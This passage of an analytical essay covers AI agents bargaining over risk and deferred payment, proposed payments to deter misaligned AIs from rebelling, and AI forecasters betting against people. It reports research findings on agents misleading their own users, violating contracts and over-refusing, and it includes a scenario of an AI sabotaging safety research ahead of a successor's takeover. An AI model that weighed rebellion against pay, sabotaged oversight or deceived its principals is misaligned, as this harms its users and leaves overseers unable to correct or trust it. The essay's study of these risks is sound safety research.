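| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

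Treating people as cautious is reasonable, since most are. But differences between models could lead agents to make trades their principals have no reason to want. Suppose two people would each value such a gamble at 7 tokens. One owns it and uses Kimi K3, and the other uses GPT-5.6 Sol. The Kimi agent would sell the gamble for 8 tokens and the GPT agent would buy it. Both agents would count this as a gain, but the buyer would be 1 token worse off.

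More realistic tasks can change a model's choice again. In one, a manager of teachers' pensions chose between a fund with a sure return and a riskier fund with a higher average return. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were nearly risk-neutral in most of the realistic tasks but strongly risk-averse in this one. In one response, Claude Opus 5 chose the sure return, explaining that the pension fund had fixed obligations and that a shortfall would hurt people who could not easily recover. That is a good reason for caution, but a model's explanation may not reflect how it made the choice. The tests also used only even chances, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would price insurance against a rare disaster.

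A principal does not have to accept a model's default level of risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a small Llama model (trained it further on chosen examples) toward two target levels of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched both.

### How patient language models are

*EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount one month to five years later. The yearly interest rates that best fitted their choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models were generally more consistent but not always more patient. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, had a rate of 11.3%.

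These differences are large enough to produce trades. At a discount rate of 3.8%, $100,000 due in five years is worth about $83,000 today, and at 11.4% it is worth about $57,000. Agents with these two defaults would see a possible gain of $26,000 from a sale, even if their principals were equally patient. Many of the models' rates are close to market interest rates, so the models may be estimating what a user could earn on savings rather than how much the user minds waiting.

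In a test of six models with 36 different user names, the name had no significant effect on the rates implied by the models' answers, while the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation. When the prompt gave the user's interest rate, each of the 15 models tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time. A principal who knows their own discount rate can therefore largely avoid the problem by stating it.

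Smaller models are less reliable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that small Qwen3 models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. By its figures, a typical person would value $100 due in 30 days at about $72, while these models would value it at $88 to $95. Reasoning step by step made one of the models less patient and a larger one more patient.

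Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the user needed results within one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but a small Qwen3 model picked the larger sum about half the time. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. A weak agent might therefore accept a generous deferred payment that arrives too late for its principal to use.

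### Whether agents know what their principals want

People find it hard to describe their own attitude to risk. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. The participants later chose between 13 new pairs, and the researchers checked how many of these choices Claude Opus 4.5 could predict:

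| What the agent received | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Written instructions therefore helped Claude get less than one extra choice in 13 right. Showing it two well-chosen earlier decisions helped as much. The problem was mainly how people described themselves, because Claude's accuracy rose to 73% when it used descriptions it had written from their earlier choices. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices reached 75%, so Claude was making good use of the data.

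People were also poor at judging which method would represent them better. When one method was more accurate, only 56% of participants chose it, which is not significantly better than guessing. The choice of model can matter too. When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

Before a negotiation over risk, a principal might therefore do better to make a few sample choices between sure and uncertain payments than to write "I am fairly cautious". The shop in the earlier example could tell its agent how much it would pay to avoid a $20,000 loss. But the experiment used simple lotteries, and people may choose less consistently between complicated contracts.

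### Whether agents find contingent or deferred terms

Keeping the principal involved can help an agent bargain, but it does not seem to help the agent find better trades. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, with another model playing the user. Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents with only a written description of the user's preferences. A conversation before the negotiation produced about half of this gain, and a user who only sent neutral messages produced none.

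The largest gains came in games about dividing money or setting a price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. There was no significant gain in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, such as food, water and firewood, where both players can benefit by trading what they value less for what they value more.

Consulting users also had a drawback, because agents misled or improperly pressured their own users in 14.3% of games, for example by misreporting the other side's offer. A principal who has to approve a complicated contingent contract would be especially vulnerable, because they may read only the agent's summary.

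Pan and colleagues fixed the terms that agents could negotiate and counted proposing any others as misbehaviour. One agent broke this rule by offering a lower hourly rate in return for guaranteed future work. An agent that proposed a price depending on a later event would probably have broken it too. The rule makes sense for agents that have no authority to add terms, but it prohibits the kind of creativity that negotiation teachers recommend.

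*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* comes closer to testing contingent terms. Sajja, Zimmermann and their co-authors (2026) had two agents, one playing a customer and the other a catering supplier, negotiate a contract in ordinary language. The agents then carried it out over several weeks, during which prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The agents could have agreed in advance on what to do if supplies fell short, but they generally left such clauses out unless the researchers prompted them to include them.

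The agents did well when little could go wrong. But in one highly uncertain setting, only 3 of 9 pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. This suggests that agents can miss a gain from contingent terms even when they are free to word the contract however they like.

The agents also violated contracts for extra profit in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when keeping to the terms was easy. Instructions or penalties against this reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned much less. These rates matter for any payment that comes later. In the drug company sale, an 8% chance that the buyer would avoid the second payment was enough to remove the seller's gain.

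Contracts that a program can carry out might reduce this problem. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test in which self-interested agents write their own contracts, in forms ranging from ordinary language to code. Contracts written in code would still need an oracle, an outside source that supplies the facts the contract depends on.

More capable models may find more of the available gains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents in supply-chain negotiations with a theoretical benchmark in which rational parties agree within two rounds. Capability affected how much value the agents created and how reliably they avoided deals that were bad for their own side. The study penalizes delay in reaching agreement, which is different from testing whether a patient agent and an impatient one will agree to a deferred payment.

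None of these experiments shows whether agents with opposing forecasts will write a contract that depends on who is right. The supplier contracts come closest, but their contingency clauses cover shocks that might disrupt supply, not disagreements about how likely those shocks are.

An experiment that let only a random half of the pairs make contingent offers would fill this gap for both agents and people. Giving copies of one model different evidence about the event would also show whether they revise their forecasts when the other side offers to bet.

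## Deals between humans and AIs over risk and delayed payment

An AI that bargains for a principal has no stake of its own in the deal. Some researchers also want to prepare for misaligned AIs, which would have a stake because training has left them with goals that their developers did not intend. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, gives the example of an AI that wants to make paperclips. If humans will retrain it or shut it down as soon as it starts making them, it loses little by trying to escape their control. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to some vetting, so that they would have something to lose if they rebelled and failed.

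Nobody knows whether AIs truly want anything. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI only has to act as if it can make deals. An AI can trade if its behaviour changes when someone offers it money or computing time.

### The price of cooperation

Suppose an AI thinks that if it rebels, it has a 50% chance of getting all the resources in the universe and a 50% chance of getting nothing. If the AI is risk-neutral, a guaranteed payment would have to be more than half of those resources for the AI to prefer it to rebelling. If the AI thinks humans are only 51% likely to keep their word, they would have to promise it about 98% of the resources, and it would have good reason to doubt such a promise.

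A cautious AI would accept far less. Thornley and MacAskill recommend aiming for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, which is a risk tolerance of $100. The utility of owning *w* dollars is then 1 − *e*^(−*w*/100). This can never exceed 1, and $500 already gives 0.993, so the rest of the universe adds almost nothing. The necessary payment *x* follows in four steps:

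1. Rebelling gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
2. Cooperating gives 0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−*x*/100)), because the AI thinks there is a 49% chance that it will get nothing.
3. The second figure is larger than the first if *e*^(−*x*/100) is less than 1/51.
4. The payment must therefore exceed 100 × ln 51 = $393.18, so $394 is enough.

In general, the AI cooperates if

payment > risk tolerance × ln(*p* ÷ (*p* − *q*))

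where *p* is the chance it gives to being paid and *q* is the chance it gives to a successful rebellion. The table shows the necessary payment for an AI with a risk tolerance of $100.

| Chance of being paid | Rebellion has a 50% chance | Rebellion has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $70 | $1.02 |
| 75% | $110 | $1.34 |
| 51% | $393 | $1.98 |
| 50.1% | $622 | $2.02 |
| 50.01% | $852 | $2.02 |
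| 10% | No amount is enough | $10.54 |
| 1% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

As the chance of payment and the chance of a successful rebellion get closer, the price rises slowly at first. Cutting the gap to a tenth of its size adds only about $230. But once payment is no more likely than a successful rebellion, no amount of money will work, because the utility of money has a ceiling and the AI would reach that ceiling more often by rebelling.

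The AI's trust in the payer therefore matters more than the size of the offer. A rival's power to outbid the developer is also limited. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developer will pay $394, and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay anything, the outsider cannot win it over even by offering the whole universe.

The $394 is the present value of everything the AI expects to receive. An AI that discounts future money at 10% a year would value a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day at that amount. Thornley and MacAskill estimate that this wage is about 0.1% of what leading companies charge for their best models, assuming the AI writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

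The gain comes from a difference in caution, as in insurance, and does not require disagreement about the future. The AI values its 50% chance of getting the universe at about $69 in cash, while humans would pay vastly more to remove the risk. Both sides would still want the deal if humans shared the AI's probabilities, so it passes the no-betting test.

If humans and an AI disagree about whether its rebellion would succeed, the AI's risk aversion makes the disagreement less harmful. A risk-neutral AI that thinks its rebellion has a 50% chance of success would demand over half of everything. Humans who put the chance at 5% might refuse to offer nearly that much, just as two litigants who both expect to win may fail to settle. But an AI with a risk tolerance of $100 and a 90% chance of being paid would want $81 if it put its chance of success at 50%, and about $6 if it put it at 5%. Humans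 could simply pay the $81.

### How cautious the AI should be

An AI can be much more tolerant of risk and still have an affordable price. With a risk tolerance of $1 million, it would need about $3.94 million in the original example, or a wage of roughly $1,000 a day. It would be close to risk-neutral in everyday decisions, valuing an even chance of $2,001 or nothing at about $1,000.

An AI that is too risk-averse is also dangerous. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates if its risk tolerance is $100, but steals if its risk tolerance is below about $14.

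Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs tens or even thousands of times the minimum payment, because humans may misjudge how cautious an AI is, how much it trusts them or how likely it thinks a rebellion is to succeed. They also think AIs may morally deserve fair pay. They recommend paying every copy of an AI, because a company can run many copies at once and each may not care about money that goes to the others.

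An advantage of constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is that an AI that saves its wages does not take bigger risks as it grows richer. But CARA also makes the AI extremely afraid of large losses. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with this attitude to human welfare might refuse a useful instruction because it slightly raised the risk of disaster.

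Payment reduces this problem if the AI expects to be able to spend the money even in a disaster, since it could then make the outcome a little less bad. If the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of being able to do so, it will follow instructions that roughly double the risk of disaster, and at 90% it will accept a tenfold increase. When the original risk is tiny, instructions could raise it a thousandfold, and the AI would need to be 99.9% sure to accept that. Thornley and MacAskill concede that payment does not fully solve the problem, and they advise against combining CARA with the sole goal of maximising welfare.

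### Why some payments have to wait

Humans can almost immediately check some of the things they might buy from an AI, such as a security flaw it reveals, but they may be unable to judge other things for years. For example, an AI's research on how to align its successors might look sound but contain a deliberate mistake. If humans pay for good and bad work alike, the AI loses nothing by cheating.

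Delaying payment until humans can judge the work gives the AI a reason to do it well. Suppose bad work would give the AI a 30% chance of rebelling successfully and, if the rebellion failed, a 20% chance of being paid by mistake. The AI would then either succeed or be paid 30% + 0.7 × 20% = 44% of the time. If good work rules out a rebellion, no payment will be enough unless the AI thinks it has more than a 44% chance of being paid for good work.

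Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, written by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris in 2025, illustrates such a deal with a story. In 2028, an AI called CoCo-Q is misaligned but too weak to take over. It quietly sabotages safety research, and its more capable successor later seizes power. The developer could instead have offered to donate to a foundation that would act on CoCo-Q's behalf if CoCo-Q stopped the sabotage and showed how it was misaligned.

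The foundation could release part of the money as soon as the developer confirmed part of the work. It would invest most of the rest until the world was stable and better tools could show whether CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal. The arrangement resembles an earnout, except that CoCo-Q, as the seller, may no longer be running when the payment is due.

A less patient AI must be paid more to wait. If it discounts at 10% a year, the payment of about $393 in the original example would have to rise to about $633 after five years, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. At 50% a year, it would have to rise to nearly $3,000. Redwood Research accepts that delayed judgment does not work for an AI that strongly prefers to use its resources now.

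In this model, a larger payment can always make up for an AI's impatience, but not always for its doubt that humans will keep their promise. Suppose the AI is certain that humans would pay today, but sees a 12% chance each year that they will lose the ability or the will to pay. If its rebellion still has a 50% chance of success, it would accept about $69 today. For a payment in five years, its chance of being paid falls to 0.88⁵ = 53%, so it needs a present value of about $295, or $474 at the time of payment if it discounts at 10% a year. For a payment in six years, the chance is 46%, which is below the rebellion's 50%, so no payment is large enough.

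An AI that expects a newer model to replace it has a reason to accept a deal, because it cannot wait for a better opportunity to rebel and its successor may have different goals. But it also has a reason to distrust the deal, because it may be switched off before the payment arrives. If it cares about something in the outside world, the foundation can spend the money on that even after the AI is switched off. If it cares about its own future, humans would have to preserve it and run it again.

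### How humans could make their promises credible

Developers choose an AI's training data and can control everything it sees. They test AIs by putting them in invented situations, so an AI may reasonably suspect that an offer is another test. If the offer is a trick to make it reveal its goals, accepting could lead the developer to retrain it. No court would enforce a promise made to an AI, because an AI is not a legal person.

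The simplest way for humans to build a record of paying AIs is to make small deals and keep them. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried this with Claude 3 Opus. They let the model object to tasks it disliked, in some cases with an offer of up to $4,000 for causes of its choice, to see whether this would stop it from deceiving them. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment helps to build a record of payment, but it provides little evidence that payment itself makes AIs more cooperative.

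A second approach is to limit when humans may lie to AIs. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposed listing the situations in which honest negotiation would be most valuable to both sides, and never deceiving AIs about those situations. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into rules that a company could adopt:

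- **Marked statements:** the company reserves a special pair of tags for statements that it promises are not deceptive. It trains its models to recognise the tags and stops users from typing them.
- **Offers without tags:** the company makes sure that a model either knows the policy or never receives a deceptive offer of cooperation.
- **Outside checks:** a compliance officer publishes a report every quarter, and the company protects staff who reveal violations.
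- **Later compensation:** the company keeps the weights of every model it has deployed, which are the learned numbers needed to run it again, unless the model asks it not to. It also states a general intention to compensate models for harm they suffer by helping, especially if it deceived them.

The draft makes an exception for false statements between the tags in the text a model first learns from, because that text includes public discussion of the tags. It also lets the company test some models with false statements there, after training those models not to trust the tags. Each exception makes the promise easier to keep but gives a sceptical AI another reason to wonder whether the promise covers its case.

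An AI could also suspect that the policy is fake. Forethought replies that an advanced model might be able to tell real online discussion from invented documents, or might doubt that a company would bother to invent them. This reply is stronger for small payments, since faking the evidence could cost more than paying. It is weaker if developers become good at training false beliefs into models. Redwood Research says that attempts to teach AIs false facts could damage human credibility.

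Legal arrangements could give an AI someone other than the developer to trust. The trustees of the foundation Redwood Research proposes would have a duty to represent the AI's interests. That duty may not be firmly binding in law, so the choice of trustees would also matter. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, goes further and argues that AIs should be able to own property and sign contracts, as corporations can. Pan told Transformer that such rights would make deals easier to enforce but are not strictly necessary.

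None of these steps would fully protect a payment due after AI has transformed society. A future government could confiscate the foundation's money or change the law. Payments that the AI can verify and use at once avoid this risk, so they may be the best place to start. However, they cannot be used to buy work that humans cannot judge.

### Whether humans can trust the AI

The AI also has to make a credible promise. Suppose humans would gain $100 from some work, and the AI would do it for $60 in cash. Each side is risk-neutral, thinks the other has a 70% chance of keeping its word, and must commit before finding out whether the other will. The AI would need a promise of at least $86 to make up for the risk of not being paid, but the humans would promise at most $70 because the work might not be done, so there is no deal. If the AI would do the work for $40 in cash, a promise of between $57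 and $70 would suit both.

A promise by one copy of an AI may not bind the other copies, which might not know about it. Redwood Research suggests training the AI on documents about the deal, or adding a summary to its later instructions. Deals for a single piece of evidence avoid most of this problem because one copy can deliver the evidence in one conversation.

Negotiating can itself be risky for the AI. Redwood Research draws on James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states go to war, in which each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Humans keep whatever they learn from a failed negotiation, while the AI by default forgets it. A misaligned AI might therefore refuse to discuss terms unless the developer first promised to compensate it for revealing its goals.

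Rewarding confessions could also encourage bad behaviour. If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, as in an example from Transformer, an AI might scheme in order to sell the evidence. In Thornley and MacAskill's version, the company instead gives the AI money to spend as it likes and learns about the AI's goals from what it buys.

### Whether training can make an AI cautious in the right way

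Most of the low prices above require AIs to be more cautious than current models seem to be, since many of the newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were almost risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still but often refused to choose. The researchers conclude that making models larger does not inevitably make them risk-neutral.

An AI can also be cautious without following CARA. Suppose an AI valued an even chance of $5 or $15 at $9, and an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at $9 million. Its risk tolerance would be about $12 for the first gamble and about $12 million for the second. An AI that followed CARA, with a fixed risk tolerance of $100, would value the second gamble at only $69 more than $5 million. A developer who tested the first AI only with small sums and assumed it followed CARA could badly underestimate how much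 it would demand to give up a chance at the universe.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that developers could train an AI to have the right kind of caution more easily than the right goals. A developer can calculate which of two gambles an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) should choose, whereas it is often hard to tell whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction properly. Training also doesn't need to produce a particular goal, because an AI that wants paperclips, staples or pens is equally open to a deal if it is cautious enough about resources. And they see little reason for an AI to abandon CARA on reflection, since a CARA agent's choices are consistent, and an agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects all of them together.

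The first experiments are moderately encouraging. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, gave four small and medium-sized models a written description of a cautious character, then trained them to behave as if that description were always present. One test question told the model that it had $70,000 and offered two gambles:

| | Chance of gaining | Chance of losing all $70,000 |
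|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 86% chance of $28,000 | 14% |
| Second gamble | 78% chance of $890,000 | 22% |

A risk-neutral agent would take the second gamble. An agent with a risk tolerance of $100 would take the first, because it cares almost entirely about avoiding the loss.

Both Gemma models learned to choose almost as cautiously as they did when given the description, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. When the researchers changed the format, for example by making the model act through a software tool, the best-trained Qwen models made the intended choice at least 90% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the standard questions. But the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it would still accept a good gamble.

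As a side effect, training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards in a separate set of questions. If the same happened in a more capable AI, training that reduced the payment it would accept for cooperating today could increase the payment it would require under a deal that pays in five years.

Dhoot and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that caution learned from small gambles carried over only partly to ones with astronomical stakes. All these gambles were hypothetical, and no safe test can offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. A misaligned AI with ambitious goals might also pretend to be cautious until it had such a chance. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil caution early in training, before an AI understands its situation well enough to pretend, but acknowledge this is speculative.

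### When a deal comes too late or offers too little

An AI that is almost certain of winning will not accept any deal, since humans cannot make payment more likely than its success. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker AIs will probably come first, including earlier versions of the same AI. These weaker AIs would have to consider that their training might fail or that an apparent opportunity might be a test. Deals with them could pay for research that helps align later, stronger AIs.

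Early AIs may be willing to trade even if they are risk-neutral. Suppose that without a deal, humans have a 60% chance of keeping control of the future, an early AI has a 1% chance of taking it, and later AIs have the remaining 39%. With the early AI's help, the humans' chance rises to 80%. They promise it 5% of all resources if they keep control, and it thinks there is a 50% chance they will honour the promise. The AI then expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% = 2% of all resources, twice what it expected without the deal. The humans expect at least 0.8 × 95% = 76%, up from 60%. Both gain at the expense of the later AIs.

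If the early AI instead had a 10% chance of taking over, it would need a promise of 25%. Humans who kept their word would then expect only 0.8 × 75% = 60%, so they would gain nothing from the deal. If the AI fully trusted them, a promise of 12.5% would be enough, and the humans would expect 70%.

Deals might be useful for only a short period. Redwood Research concentrates on AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control, and expects a misaligned AI's chances to rise sharply once it can do all the work of AI research. If progress is fast, developers who have little need for a deal might be unable to offer enough within months. The gain from a deal may also be small if the AI's work is only slightly better than the work of a model the developer already trusts, or if the AI's goals are so abhorrent that humans would not want to fund them.

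The people negotiating with an AI may also lack the authority to pay it. A company can offer its own money or computing time, but it cannot commit governments or future generations to hand over a share of the universe. A government might object to a private company negotiating with a dangerous AI at all. An outside research group has even less to offer, because it cannot promise that the developer will preserve the AI or leave its goals unchanged. The problem is much smaller with a cautious AI that wants a few hundred dollars, which a company could pay from its ordinary budget.

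## Whether a better AI forecaster exploits the human it bets with

An AI that forecasts better than the people it deals with could win money from them by betting on their mistakes. How serious this danger is depends partly on how much better the AI forecasts.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always answered 50% would score 50. These are the scores that Harford (2026) gives in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*:

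| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | Over 61 |

The best AIs therefore match superforecasters on this test and clearly beat ordinary people. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AIs have answered different questions since. The benchmark adjusts for difficulty, though the institute warned in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters also object that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where having the data helps more than judgment. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells forecasting services.

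The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a fairer comparison by giving the same questions to ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
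| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. At a score of −20, the bots typically gave the outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. At −0.26, they gave it more than 99% as much, and luck could easily explain the gap. Individually, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

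On questions that trade in a busy market, the price is hard for anyone to beat. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on questions dated 1 July 2026, 54 of which matched a Polymarket question. When the models could search, six scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Without search, all eight scored below it. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price on half of its questions, but the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. A person who looks up the price can therefore match or beat most AIs on such questions.

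Results from real betting are mixed. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let six models trade with $10,000 each from January to March 2026. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, and they lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket. Those models are now old. In July, Alexander (2026) repeated a start-up founder's claim in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but founders whose AIs lost money had less reason to talk about it. An AI that cannot beat a market may still beat one person who has not looked at the market price.

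### The argument that the bet is exploitative

Suppose an AI puts the chance that a new railway line will open this year at 90%, and Vera puts it at 50%. The AI pays Vera 70 cents, and she agrees to pay it $1 if the line opens this year. Each expects to gain 20 cents. If the AI's forecast is right, Vera pays out 90 cents on average, so she loses an average of 20 cents.

The argument that the AI exploits her has five premises:

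1. On questions like this, the AI forecasts more accurately than Vera.
2. The AI, or the company that runs it, knows this.
3. Vera accepts only because of her own forecast. The bet does not insure her against anything, and she does not enjoy gambling.
4. The bet creates nothing of value, so whatever the AI gains on average, she loses.
5. It is unfair to profit from a mistake that you know someone is making.

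Forecasting scores show how much money is at stake. A forecast's squared error is the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the AI and Vera always bet at a price halfway between their forecasts, with a payout of $1 for each percentage point by which they differ. Then

AI's profit in dollars = 50 × (Vera's squared error − AI's squared error)

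In the railway example, the payout is $40 and the price is $28. If the line opens, the AI gains 50 × (0.25 − 0.01) = $12. If it doesn't open, the AI loses 50 × (0.81 − 0.25) = $28. Over many bets, the forecaster with the smaller average error makes money overall.

The ForecastBench scores imply average squared errors of about 0.138 for an ordinary person and 0.097 for the best AI. By this rough conversion, the AI would win about $2 per question from an ordinary person and nothing from a superforecaster. A superforecaster would also win about $2 per question from an ordinary person, but an AI can offer such bets to millions of people at once.

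### Unfair gains and plain harm

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that one party exploits another by taking unfair advantage of them. In his account, the victim may end up worse off, but exploitation can also be mutually advantageous, with both sides gaining on unfair terms. For example, a driver stranded in a snowstorm might pay $500 for a tow that normally costs $100. The driver benefits from the tow, but the company has used the emergency to overcharge. Wertheimer's fair price is roughly the one a competitive market would produce, where neither side can profit from the other's special vulnerability or poor judgment.

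Vera and the AI both expect to gain from their bet, but Vera gains only by her own forecast, unlike the stranded driver, who benefits by anyone's estimate. The bet fails the no-betting test because no single probability gives both sides an expected gain. If the AI is right, Vera is worse off on average. The bet is therefore harmful exploitation, rather than the mutually advantageous kind, if the AI is taking unfair advantage of her.

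Whether the AI exploits Vera by betting with her depends heavily on what the AI knows. If it has no reason to think its forecasts are better than hers, the bet is an ordinary gamble between two parties who disagree, and either may be wrong.

### Whether Vera's agreement makes the bet fair

Vera bet voluntarily, but Wertheimer accepted that people can consent to exploitation. He also treated whether a deal is unfair as a separate question from whether anyone should forbid it. Vera's consent would be good evidence that the bet is good for her if it depended on her tastes, but it rests on a forecast, which can be wrong. Her right to make her own decisions is a reason to let her bet, but it does not show that the AI is treating her fairly.

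Vera could also have learned from the offer, since an AI that pays 70 cents must think the chance is above 70%. If she knows the AI has a good record, she is partly responsible if she ignores that evidence. But Magnani and Oprea's experiment suggests that many people ignore what another person's willingness to trade implies, so the AI could expect Vera to do the same. The objection to the bet is even stronger if the AI hides its record.

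Vera might learn to trust the AI by losing money to it. If the AI's 90% forecasts are right, it takes about eight bets like this one, on average, before the results favour its forecasts over hers by 20 to 1. If its forecasts were 60% instead, it would take about 150 bets. She could learn as much by betting one cent each time, or for free by looking at the AI's past forecasts.

The best reply is that Vera may know more than the AI, for example if she is an engineer on the railway. Even with search, the models that Wang and colleagues tested scored about 50 on average on questions about weather and culture, no better than always answering 50%. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts still rate AIs below top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Developers also control what an AI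 sees, so they could give humans an advantage by hiding news from it before a bet.

However, the AI can choose which bets to offer. If it offers bets only on topics where it has a good record, its average score across all topics will understate its advantage in those bets.

### Insider traders and casinos

American law generally lets people profit from better information. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that having non-public market information does not by itself create a duty to disclose it before trading. That duty comes from a relationship of trust. By this standard, an AI that studies public reports is like a diligent analyst, but one that reads about a construction delay in a user's private messages and then bets on the opening date is more like an insider. The clearest abuse would be for an assistant to bet against Vera using what she had told it in confidence.

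A casino also profits from people who lose on average, but they lose a much smaller share of their stakes. In roulette with a single zero, a bet on red wins 18 times out of 37, so a player loses 2.7% of the stake on average. Vera risks 30 cents to win 70, and if the AI is right, she loses 20 cents on average, or two-thirds of her stake.

Most roulette players also know that the odds are against them and play for fun, whereas Vera thinks she is making money. But publishing the odds does not protect a player who reads them and still believes that red is "due". That player is making the same kind of mistake as Vera, and the casino profits from it.

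### Deals that benefit the human by the AI's own forecast

Insurers usually estimate risks better than their customers, but the customers can still gain from buying insurance. Suppose an AI insurer puts the chance that fire will destroy Vera's $200,000 house this year at 1%, so the expected loss is $2,000. If Vera has CARA utility and a risk tolerance of $200,000, full cover is worth about $3,400 to her at that probability. At a premium of $2,400, she gains about $1,000 and the insurer gains $400 before expenses.

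This suggests testing whether the human would still want the deal after adopting the AI's forecast. The test is a one-sided version of Gayer and colleagues' rule that each party must think a trade is good for all the others. The railway bet fails because Vera would want at least 90 cents for the claim if she shared the AI's forecast. The fire insurance passes at any premium up to about $3,400. If Vera overestimated the chance of fire at 3%, she would pay up to about $10,000, so the test would stop the AI from using her mistake to charge her $8,000.

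But the test allows the AI to take almost the whole gain. At a premium of $3,350, Vera gains less than $60 and the AI gains $1,350, or 96% of the total. If other insurers would charge $2,400 in a competitive market, this is mutually advantageous exploitation by Wertheimer's standard. A rule could also limit the AI to the competitive price, but there may be no such price for a one-off deal such as the sale of a company.

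As with the no-betting test, a harmful bet can also pass this test if it is part of a useful sale. Suppose an AI is the buyer in the drug company example and its 30% forecast of approval is right. At prices of $115 million with approval and $15 million without it, the human seller gains only $1 million on average, while the AI gains $9 million. This deal passes, although the seller would have gained $5 million on average at the safer prices of $105 million and $25 million. Testing the bet separately would solve this problem.

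The test can also block good bets. If Vera is an engineer who knows that the line cannot open this year, selling the claim for 70 cents is an excellent deal for her, but the sale fails the test because the AI's forecast is wrong.

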